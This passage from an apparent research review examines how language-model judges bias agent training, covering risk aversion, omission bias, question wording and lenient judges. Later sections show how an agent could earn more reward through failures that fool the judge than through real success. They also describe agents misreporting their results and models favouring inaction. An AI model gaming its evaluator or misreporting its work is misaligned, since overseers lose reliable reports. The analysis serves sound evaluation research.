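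The proposal also uses the link between reward and utility in reverse. During training, developers would pay the system, and let it see the payments, according to a formula that makes its utility rise in proportion to its reward. For example, a reward of 0.5 could earn $29 and a reward of 1 could earn $69. A system that maximizes average reward is indifferent between a sure 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0, so it would also be indifferent between a sure $29 and an even chance of $69 or nothing, which is worth about $35 on average. The formula guarantees that maximizing reward also maximizes utility during training, but the system may not value money in the same way afterwards.

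The nearest experiment trains risk aversion without a judge's scores. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the utility function with α at 0.01. One copy of a model had such a description in its prompt. A second copy answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions without seeing the description, and training moved its word probabilities towards those of the first copy. The training questions excluded choices between two options with stated probabilities, which the researchers reserved for testing.

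The method made models substantially more risk-averse, but unevenly. Two Gemma models ended up behaving much like the copies that had the description in their prompts, while two Qwen models improved much less on average. When the test format changed, for instance to having the model act through a tool or divide up a budget, the best-trained version of each Qwen model made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on answers to the menus. For Gemma, training on the menus worked as well or better.

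Training also overshot for the larger Gemma model on gambles close to the point of indifference, where it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. All four models also became more inclined to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, although nobody had trained them to do so. These results show that training can change a model's risk attitude and carry it over to new kinds of decision. Whether a judge's curved scores would have the same effect remains untested, because no agent in the experiment learned from scores.

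Developers can also leave the scores alone and change what training does with them. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward with

(1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × reward))

If β is close to zero, this is almost the same as the average. A positive β gives more weight to the best rewards, and a negative β gives more weight to the worst. An even chance of a reward of 1 or 0 is worth 0.5 to an agent that maximizes its average reward, 0.83 if β is 4, and 0.17 if β is −4.

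Jiang and colleagues used positive values of β to help five models find less obvious solutions to mathematics problems. The chance that at least one of many attempts was correct rose consistently, and the accuracy of single attempts stayed the same or improved. In a simpler experiment with 100 possible actions, the agent started out favouring an action with a reward of 0.6, although another had a reward of 1. With ordinary training the agent never switched, but with β at 4 or more it found the better action. Each action always gave the same reward, so these agents learned to try more actions, not to accept the risk of a bad outcome. The experiment also shows that the calculations above may not predict what an agent learns, because ordinary training may never reach the policy that its scores favour.

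Another approach maximizes the average over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst three quarters. For the even chance of £12, the average is £6 over all outcomes but £4 over the worst three quarters, so an agent trained to maximize the second average would prefer a sure £5. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used this objective to make harmful replies rarer. They trained a single model whose users can choose after training what share of outcomes to average, and it performed about as well as models trained for one share each. Building the chosen share into the model's parameters controlled its caution more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

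*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) sets an agent's risk attitude separately from its rewards, using a parameter β that changes how strongly the agent learns from surprises. A risk-averse agent learns more from a disappointment than from an equally large pleasant surprise. If rewards follow a bell curve, the agent's certainty equivalent (the guaranteed amount it values as much as the uncertain reward) is the average plus β/2 times the variance. For savings that average £6 with a standard deviation of £2, a β of −0.5 gives £5. The researchers trained five agents to cross a small grid where wind could blow them into water, giving all five the same rewards but each a different β.

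An agent's risk attitude therefore depends on both the judge's scores and the training objective, and the two can offset each other. If a judge scores savings with an exponent of 0.2, scaled so that £12 earns 1, an agent trained in the ordinary way would value an even chance of £12 at £0.38. Jiang and colleagues' objective with β at 4 would raise that to £4.76, fairly close to the gamble's average payout of £6. But a developer would need to know how the judge's scores rise with money before choosing β, because if the scores were proportional to money, the same setting would lead the agent to value the gamble at £9.97.

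## Do judges prefer inaction, and would agents become passive?

The risk attitudes described so far depend mostly on how good or bad an outcome is, but a judge's scores may also depend on whether the agent caused the outcome by acting or by doing nothing. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Suppose one shopping agent cancels an order the user wanted, another fails to cancel an order the user didn't want, and each mistake costs £20. A judge with omission bias would give the first agent the lower score, so training on its scores could teach an agent to do less.

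### Omission bias in people

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students about John, a club tennis player whose opponent in a final is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains the pepper. In another, the opponent orders that dressing unprompted, and John deliberately says nothing. The opponent falls ill either way, as John hoped. 65% of the students rated staying silent as less immoral than recommending the dressing. Among those students, most who explained their view of causes said John did more to cause the illness when he recommended the dressing.

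People often have good reasons to treat acts and omissions differently. A user may want an agent to leave an account alone unless told otherwise, and someone who causes harm by acting usually intends it more clearly than someone who fails to prevent it. Spranca and colleagues therefore tried to hold intentions constant in a second version, in which John is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it. Of the 33 students who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, ten still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse.

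In another of their experiments, 48 students were told the risks of treating a patient and of doing nothing, and rated each option from −100 to +100. In some cases, the patient had a 20% chance of brain damage without treatment and a 15% chance with it. In others, the risks were reversed. The table averages the ratings students gave when they imagined being a doctor, a patient and a public health official.

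| | Option carries a 15% risk | Option carries a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | +62 | −37 |
| Treating | +49 | −57 |

Students rated treatment 13 to 20 points lower than doing nothing when both carried the same risk. But when treatment was safer, they rated it far higher, at +49 against −37, and preferred the riskier inaction in only 13% of comparisons. An agent rewarded with these average ratings would learn to treat whenever treatment was safer, so omission bias in scores doesn't necessarily make an agent passive.

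The bias changed most people's choices in a 1990 vaccination study by Ritov and Baron, summarised in Baron and Ritov (1994), *Reference points and omission bias*. People imagined that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Anyone who cared only about a child's chance of survival would accept a vaccine that killed up to 9 in 10,000. Most people set a limit well below that, accepting about 5 on average, as if a death from the vaccine counted about twice as much as a death from flu. They were much less reluctant if they learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway.

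Yeung, in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, pooled 21 samples and found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, but described the literature as inconsistent.

Omission bias is easy to confuse with status quo bias, because leaving things as they are usually requires no action. Baron and Ritov describe an earlier experiment in which they separated the two. When keeping the status quo required action, people favoured change. When both options changed things, people still preferred the one that required no action. The preference for change that Malberg and colleagues found in language models therefore doesn't show whether models also prefer action.

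### Do language models favour inaction?

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that tested this more directly. In the first, 285 people in the United States and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing, and nine questions that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting might help more people. They did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

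A model that habitually answers "no" can appear to prefer inaction. Answering "no" to "Will you report your colleague?" means doing nothing, but if the question is "Will you keep quiet?", doing nothing requires a "yes", so omission bias and a bias towards "no" predict different answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder's second experiment used reworded but logically equivalent dilemmas, with 474 new participants. The models showed both biases, while people's answers stayed relatively stable. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) attributes the yes–no bias to the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt, not to shifts in moral judgment.

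The third experiment used everyday problems from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models again showed both biases, and people showed neither. This makes it less likely that the models' biases depended on the dramatic stakes of the first set of dilemmas. But the models were still answering questions about what someone should do, rather than scoring a completed attempt.

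### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests omission bias with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it unless the driver objects, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. Doing nothing prolongs the deer's suffering in the first version and ends it in the second.

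| "Will you have your friend kill the deer?" | "Will you stop your friend?" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Omission bias: inaction both times, with opposite outcomes |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias: action both times, with opposite outcomes |
| Yes | No | Consistent preference for killing the deer |
| No | Yes | Consistent preference for letting it live |

Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas that were likely to expose omission bias. They had GPT-4.1-mini answer each pair from the perspective of five schools of moral philosophy, and kept the pair if at least two schools consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The rates below describe these hard cases, on which the eight main models showed omission bias 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% in a random sample from the full set.

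| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
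| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In each of the three families, the larger model showed less omission bias, but with only two sizes per family this is weak evidence of a general trend. The models also differed in the direction of their bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to act both times far more often than it chose not to act both times. In a further test of five models, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 also leaned slightly towards action. GPT-4o had favoured inaction in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's experiments, so the choice of dilemmas probably matters a lot.

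A model that answered at random would say "no" to both questions 25% of the time and "yes" to both 25% of the time, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than the omission rate alone. A more serious problem is that "no" means inaction in every question, so the test's rates combine omission bias with any habit of answering "no".

### Prompts that reduce the bias can also reverse it

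In the main test, models could answer only "yes" or "no", without explaining. Lee and colleagues then tried four prompts that asked for reasoning. The table gives averages across the same eight models.

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
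| Answer, argue the opposite, then answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, then answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Prompting models to think step by step cut omission bias by more than half, but it also increased action bias, so consistency rose by only about half as much as omission bias fell. For the larger Llama model, the prompt reduced consistency from 84% to 75% because action bias rose much more than omission bias fell.

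One model skews the average for the moral-principle prompt. Omission bias rose from 49% to 90% in the smaller Llama model but fell from an average of 27% to 11% across the other seven, about the same as with step-by-step reasoning.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the last two prompts failed because they asked for a tentative answer first. A model whose first answer favours inaction may use its reasoning to justify that answer. If this is right, a judge that must give its verdict before explaining it could also be more prone to omission bias. This remains a guess, because the experiment tested models making choices rather than judging them.

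### How a judge could make an agent passive

Suppose doing nothing leads to harm in 30% of attempts and acting reduces this to 20%. An unbiased judge subtracts 1 point for each harm. A judge with omission bias subtracts 1 point when the harm follows inaction, but w points when it follows action. The average scores are

doing nothing: −0.30

acting: −0.20 × w

Doing nothing scores better if w is above 1.5. The next table shows what group-relative training would do with ten attempts that act and ten that don't, if harm occurs at exactly these rates.

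| Weight w on harm from acting | Average score for acting | Average score for doing nothing | Average advantage of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.12 |
| 1.5 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.16 |

With a weight of 2, which is roughly what the reluctant people in the vaccination study implied, training would make the agent act less often even though acting prevents a third of the harm. In general, the weight that tips the balance is

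w = harm rate without acting / harm rate when acting

If acting cuts the risk of harm from 30% to 3%, a judge will prefer inaction only if it weights harm caused by acting more than 10 times as heavily as harm caused by not acting. If acting cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, as in the medical experiment, a weight above 1.33 is enough. Omission bias is therefore most likely to cause passivity when action helps only modestly.

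The medical ratings suggest that a judge could also subtract points for acting, whatever the result. Students rated treatment, when it was the safer option, 13 points lower than inaction when inaction was safer. Suppose a judge deducts 10 points for a harm. An action that cuts the harm's probability from 30% to 20% then raises the average score by 1 point, so a fixed deduction of more than 1 point for acting would make inaction score better. If the judge deducts 100 points for the harm, the deduction for acting would have to exceed 10 points to have the same effect. A fixed deduction would therefore mainly discourage small, useful actions, such as correcting a minor error in an order.

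The students' deduction for acting rarely changed which option they preferred, perhaps because they rated both options side by side with the risks stated. With the options presented this way, a 5-point difference in risk produced a difference of at least 86 points in their average ratings. A judge that scores trajectories separately usually sees one attempt and what followed, without the odds or the alternative. If it distinguishes less sharply between good and bad decisions, a small deduction for acting could determine which decision scores higher.

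### Doing nothing may leave nothing to criticise

An agent could become passive even if the judge weighs harm from action and inaction equally. Suppose a customer-service agent has to find and refund duplicate charges. If it refunds the wrong customer, the trajectory shows the mistake, but if it misses a duplicate charge, the trajectory may show only that it opened a few pages, and the customer may not complain until much later.

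In the earlier example, inaction leads to harm 30% of the time and action 20% of the time. If the judge sees all the harm from acting but only half the harm from inaction, it counts 20% and 15%. Doing nothing then scores better without any omission bias. If d is the share of the harm from inaction that the judge notices, doing nothing scores better when

w / d > 1.5

The two effects can combine. Neither a weight of 1.2 nor seeing only 75% of the harm from inaction would be enough alone to make inaction score better, but together they would, because 1.2 divided by 0.75 is 1.6. A judge that never noticed harm from inaction would favour doing nothing over any action that carried some risk.

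OSReward finds that judges of computer-using agents mostly err by accepting incomplete tasks. This makes the route plausible, since such a judge misses something the agent didn't do. However, a judge that misses an unfinished task could still notice when an agent fails to prevent harm.

Passivity could also be hard to reverse, because an agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all do nothing and receive the same score.

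### Judges may also reward needless action

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) reports the opposite problem: a system that advises on university students recommended too much action. The study used the records of 800 students and a rule for determining from their final results who had needed help. By this rule, 70.1% needed no help on day 56 of the course, but GPT-4o recommended action for 73%, so at least three in five of the students who needed no help must have received a recommendation. A prompt designed to stop this made the system recommend too little action.

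Atkinson then had a language-model judge score the advice. It gave confident explanations of why a student needed a tutor's call higher scores than a correct but terse "no action". Training on those scores could lead an agent to recommend more interventions. However, the judge may have preferred a full explanation to a bare label. A fair test would compare equally well-written cases for acting and for doing nothing. Atkinson works for a company that develops an alternative to these language-model systems, which is another reason to want a replication.

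Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, collected pairs of better and worse trajectories from agents that use tools. The worse ones often contained redundant tool calls or blind retries, in which the agent repeats a failed call without changing its approach. All the types of judge tested had substantial difficulty choosing the better trajectory. This suggests that judges fail to penalize some needless action, but it doesn't show that they prefer it. The worse trajectories also contained many other faults, including giving up too early. Detailed criteria may help, since the language models that first scored the trajectories used rubrics covering such faults.

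Agents can also look restrained after acting too soon. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancel a flight, discover that no suitable replacement exists, and then report that they couldn't rebook. A judge that read only the final message might mistake this for a sensible decision to stop. Liu and colleagues therefore had a model judge the final message and also checked the log for actions that change something, such as a cancellation.

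### When would each tendency win?

For most tasks that a user explicitly requests, the reward for finishing should outweigh a moderate omission bias. Return to the example in which acting reduces the chance of harm from 30% to 20%. Suppose acting also completes the user's task half the time, and the judge gives 1 point for completion. The average score for acting is now

0.50 − 0.20 × w

Doing nothing still averages −0.30, so it scores better than acting only if w is above 4, twice the weight implied by the reluctant people in the vaccination study. Needless steps are then a more likely problem than passivity, especially in systems like Yang and colleagues' web agent, where training reinforces needless steps along with useful ones unless the judge deducts points for them.

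Passivity is more likely when doing nothing can count as a successful attempt. An agent that monitors an account, for example, may correctly leave it alone most of the time. If the judge can easily detect the damage from a wrong action but not from a missed problem, inaction is the safer way to earn a high score. The judge's bias toward inaction matters more if users rarely ask for a specific action, because the agent then has few chances to offset it by earning points for completing a request.

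Judges' preferences are harder to predict when the agent gives advice, because recommending nothing can look like failing to do the job. A judge that evaluates the written advice may favour intervention, as Atkinson's did. A judge that sees the later results may instead blame the adviser for a recommendation that went wrong, while overlooking students who needed help and received none. The same model could therefore push an agent toward or away from intervening, depending on what it sees and what the criteria reward.

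### Testing agents trained on the scores

Lee and colleagues changed only the prompt and left training to future work. Atkinson, Wang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues also didn't train an agent on a judge's scores and then measure how often it acted, so none of these studies can show whether omission bias in those scores would make an agent passive.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder's fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, one its developer had tuned as a chatbot, and one other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and answering "no". Maier, as quoted by Dolan, attributes these biases to training on what the company and its users considered good behaviour. Models may therefore favour inaction because people approve of cautious replies. But chatbot tuning changes many things at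 once, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of people's ratings. It also measured answers to dilemmas, not what an agent does.

Researchers could test directly whether a judge's scores make agents passive by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with those scores and the other with an automatic check of all the harm from both action and inaction. They could then compare the copies on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, which contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. The best of 17 agents got both right in only 59.5% of pairs, and an agent that always acted or always held back would score zero. If the judge's scores made an agent passive, it should do worse than the other copy on the tasks that call for action and hold back more often on the others. If they only made it less capable, it would probably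 do worse on both.

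## Does the wording of a success question change the reward?

The moral dilemmas in the previous section couldn't fully separate a preference for inaction from a habit of answering "no". Success detectors have a similar problem because they reduce a whole trajectory to one word. A developer can ask whether the agent succeeded, whether it failed, or which of the two happened. The correct answer depends on the same fact in all three cases, so an unbiased judge would give a trajectory the same reward under each wording.

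### Agreeing with the question

Survey researchers have known for decades that people tend to answer "yes" or "agree" regardless of what a question says, a tendency called *acquiescence*. "Is the weather good?" can get a different response from "Is the weather good or bad?" because the first version offers a statement to agree with. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the effect. One explanation is that people avoid contradicting the presumed authority behind a questionnaire. Survey design guidelines therefore advise against yes–no and agree–disagree questions.

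A judge could also lean towards an answer for other reasons. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates four influences on a model's reply: its stance on the issue, the position of the answers, the words themselves and the verdict they express. The last three have different effects on reward. Suppose an unbiased judge would accept a doubtful trajectory half the time, and a bias adds 10 percentage points to whichever answer it favours. The table shows the average reward, assuming the prompt always lists "yes" before "no".

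| What the judge favours | "Did the agent succeed?" | "Did the agent fail?" | "Success or failure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The word "yes" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The word "no" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The first answer listed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A favourable verdict | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Reversing a question can also lead to a scoring mistake. After "Did the agent fail?", the program has to award the 1 for a "no". If it still awards the 1 for a "yes", training would reward the agent for failing. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) warn of the same mistake in *JudgeSense*, a benchmark of how judges respond to rephrased prompts, because a judge can seem to contradict itself if researchers reverse the question but not the label.

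Even with the labels right, the two questions may not be exact opposites. An agent that put the correct phone case in the cart along with a second, unwanted one has arguably neither succeeded nor failed. Research on moral judgment has the same problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* notes that neither swapping one verb, such as "approve" for "oppose", nor rewriting the whole question gives a perfect logical opposite. Naming only one outcome may also influence the judge's reasoning. *FramingQA* compares questions that name the correct answer with questions that name a wrong one, and attributes the resulting errors to models reasoning from a false assumption in the question, not to social pressure.

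### Do models favour the word "no"?

Braun tested five models for acquiescence on 3,394 questions in English and similar or smaller numbers in German and Polish. All the texts were legal documents, but nearly half of the English questions were about language, such as whether a sentence is a definition. Each question came in five wordings that asked for a one-word answer. For a contract clause, the neutral wording asked the model to choose "valid" or "void". The other four asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid (once with "do you agree" and once with "don't you agree"), and whether the model disagreed.

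The table is calculated from the paper's English counts and shows how often each model's answer amounted to "valid" or the equivalent first option in other tasks. It leaves out "don't you agree" because a "yes" to that question is ambiguous.

| Model | Valid or void? | Is it valid? | Do you agree that it is valid? | Do you disagree that it is valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
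| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

The second column is lower than the first for every model, by 15 to 41 points, whereas acquiescence would make it higher. The pattern didn't hold in the other languages. When the question changed from neutral to yes–no, GPT-4o's negative answers rose by 70% in English but fell by 24% in German.

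Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The results for the plain yes–no question fit that conclusion, but those for the "disagree" question don't. Answering "no" to the "disagree" question means that the clause is valid, so a bias towards "no" should make the last column higher than the first, but it is lower for all five models. Braun bases the conclusion on a comparison between the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question and the number of "void" answers to the neutral one, although those answers have opposite meanings. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, judged clauses valid 2,915 times under the neutral wording. To be consistent, it should have answered "no" to the "disagree" question equally often, but it did so only 1,390 times.

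The counts fit two other patterns better. Every yes–no wording made models reject the statement more often than the neutral wording did, and four of the five models answered "yes" too often across the "agree" and "disagree" questions combined. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the statement 38% of the time and disagreed with it 92% of the time, so it must have answered "yes" to both questions in at least 30% of cases. That resembles acquiescence, but it could also be a preference for the first answer listed, since the prompts put "yes" before "no". The experiment therefore shows that wording can change verdicts substantially, but it is weak evidence that models favour "no".

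There is better evidence of that habit in a few newer models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether using a tool would be a wise choice in various situations. All 16 models in its main panel leaned against using the tool. Replacing "wise" with phrases such as "appropriate" or "the right tool" left at least 15 of them leaning the same way. The researchers then reversed the question in three ways, so that "no" favoured using the tool. Seven models still leaned against using it under all three reversed wordings, which suggests real caution about tools. Four others, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, mostly answered "no" whether the question was original or reversed. They said "yes" 15% to 20% of the time to the original question and, with one exception, 9% to 26% of the time to the reversed ones. Taken literally, these answers would mean that the four models rarely favoured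 the tool under the original wording but usually favoured it under the reversed ones.

If these four models had the same habit as success detectors, "Did the agent succeed?" would produce few rewards and "Did the agent fail?" would produce many. A developer who tried only rewordings that all ask about success, or all ask about failure, would miss this difference.

### Judges that accept failed attempts

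Andrade and colleagues found a different bias when models judged agents. They collected about 1,300 trajectories from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. According to the checking scripts, the agents had succeeded on 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks. Each judge saw the screenshots and actions and labelled the attempt a success, a partial success or a failure, and only a success earned a reward of 1.

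| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% |

Several of the paper's failure-detection rates are below the 50% minimum given in its summary, including 26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the web tasks alone. The stronger judges did better, but GPT-5 accepted more than a fifth of failures as successes.

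In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on its packaging. It searched for the product, added an item to the cart without comparing prices, and stopped before checking out. The judge wrote that the agent had completed every necessary step. In another example, the judge wrote that the agent had never compared the prices of red blankets and that its final claim to have found the cheapest one was misleading, but it still passed the agent.

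Andrade and colleagues also tried offering only two labels, success and failure, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. On the web tasks, failure detection fell from 47% to 36%, while the share of successes accepted stayed at 90%. The average reward exceeded the true success rate by 26 points with three labels and by 34 points with two. A likely reason is that "partial success" lets the judge mark down a doubtful attempt mildly, and the program turns that label into a 0. On the desktop tasks, the change made almost no difference (63% against 61%). The evidence against binary questions therefore comes from one judge and mostly from one benchmark, though adding a third label is easy. Scales with more than three levels had no clear further benefit.

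Judges that don't look at screenshots can be lenient too. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students and then judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but detected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

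This fault is hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and detects 25% of invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that approves everything, which is right 92.5% of the time.

Models can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements, so a developer can't assume that a judge will be lenient on every kind of task.

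### Can one model have both biases?

The experiments differ in subject, allowed answers and what the model sees before it answers, so a model could reject too many statements about contracts and still accept too many failed attempts.

The subject alone doesn't explain the contrast well. Contracts have little in common with shopping sites, but the student feedback is plain text too, and most judges were very lenient about it. The type of task may matter more, because Jain and colleagues' judges were deciding whether someone had done a job properly, while a model that classifies a clause isn't evaluating anyone's work. GPT-4o was used in both experiments, so the contrast isn't simply between different models, although the leniency figures describe most of the 14 judges and not necessarily GPT-4o.

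Andrade and colleagues mostly asked for labels such as "success" and "failure", so a preference for the word "yes" or "no" could not have affected those scores. They also tried 28 scoring templates, some of which rephrased or reordered the labels or had the judge mark statements about the attempt as true or false. Judges still favoured the top of the scale under nearly all of them. This suggests a bias towards the favourable verdict rather than a particular word, which would raise the reward whichever success question the developer asked. A judge with that bias and a preference for the word "no" would be especially lenient if asked "Did the agent fail?", because both would favour the same answer, whereas they would partly offset each other under "Did the agent succeed?".

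Seeing a plausible record of work probably also contributes. The judges did not see the agents' written reasoning, so polished prose can't be the main cause, but a series of sensible-looking clicks can also be persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 71% of failures on the web tasks when it described how to do the task before seeing the trajectory, but only 49% when it wrote the description with the trajectory in view. Models that have already seen the trajectory tend to write a description that fits what the agent did. Writing the description first is the basis of Self-Grounded Verification, a correction that a later section covers.

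These explanations are compatible, and telling them apart would require asking judges about the same trajectories in each wording. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare judges' answers to positively and negatively worded questions, and describe the effect of such framing on evaluation as largely unexplored. Repeating their comparison on agent trajectories, and adding the neutral question with its labels in both orders, would show which row of the first table fits each judge.

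Negative wording may have a separate advantage when a judge compares two answers. *GRP* (2025) asks judges to pick the worse answer instead of the better one. Judges then tended to give the same verdict more often when the two answers swapped places, which accounts for part of the accuracy gain the paper reports.

### How false positives change what pays

A short formula shows what happens to the reward when a judge accepts failures. Let p be the agent's true success rate. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts. Successes add TPR × p to the average reward, and failures add FPR × (1 − p), so

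average reward = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) stay fixed and the TPR is higher, a policy that succeeds more often always gets a higher average reward, but the reward is still a distorted measure of success. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. This judge overrates agents whose true success rate is below 75% and underrates those above it. If an agent's true success rate improved from 50% to 90%, its average reward would rise only from 0.60 to 0.84.

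A more serious problem arises when the false positive rate depends on the policy. An agent that succeeds half the time could then score lower than one that succeeds less often but whose failures look more convincing.

| | Ordinary failures | Convincing failures |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| TPR | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| FPR | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reward from successes | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Reward from failures | 0.25 | 0.49 |
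| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The worse agent gets more reward, and nearly two thirds of that reward comes from failed attempts. It would get more reward than the better agent whenever the judge accepted more than about 61% of its failures.

An agent can therefore raise its reward either by succeeding more often or by getting the judge to accept more of its failures. For the first agent in the table, a 10-point rise in the success rate adds 0.04 to the average reward, while a 10-point rise in the share of failures that the judge accepts adds 0.05. If convincing failures are also easier to learn than successes, training may well favour them.

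The same thing happens within a group of attempts. Suppose one attempt succeeds, one fails convincingly and two fail obviously. The judge scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the success and the convincing failure each get an advantage of +1, and the obvious failures each get −1. Training then reinforces the convincing failure as strongly as the success.

The false positive rate varies between agents. Andrade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge three agents on the same web tasks. It accepted 37% of failures by agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but 53% of failures by a stronger agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A difference of that size could rank a worse agent above a better one. With a TPR of 0.9, an agent that succeeded 50% of the time would receive an average reward of 0.635 at the 37% rate, while one that succeeded 30% of the time would receive 0.641 at the 53% rate.

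In this comparison, however, the agent with the more convincing failures also succeeded most often (47%, against 33% and 31%). The judge exaggerated that agent's lead but still ranked the agents correctly. The comparison also used agents that had already been trained, so it doesn't show that training on a judge's verdicts makes failures more convincing. A later section covers training runs with false positives.

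Wording affects the reward by changing the judge's TPR, its FPR, or both. An equal rise in both would act much like the constant shift described earlier, which cancels out when training compares attempts. Switching from three labels to two on the web tasks was worse because it raised the FPR from 0.53 to 0.64 and left the TPR at 0.90. The gap between the two rates fell from 0.37 to 0.26, so the difference in average reward between successful and failed attempts shrank by about 30%.

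A wording that makes the judge stricter usually makes it wrongly reject more items too. When Braun changed the English questions from neutral to yes–no, GPT-4o's correct rejections rose by 48% and its wrong rejections by 29%. Gemma 2's wrong rejections more than quadrupled. Whether accuracy improves overall depends on which error was more common before the change. Under the neutral wording, Mistral wrongly accepted 40 items (48% of the total) in a task about confidentiality clauses, so rejecting more items improved its accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly accepted only 2% in a task about non-compete clauses, and rejecting more items made it less accurate.

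### What happened when Motif's prompt changed

A change in wording matters most if it alters what the trained agent does. Klissarov and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Motif, their NetHack system, in which Llama 2 70B judged pairs of game messages. They wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning. It called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the judge to comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. The judge relabelled the same 500,000 pairs, and the researchers trained new reward models and agents on its answers.

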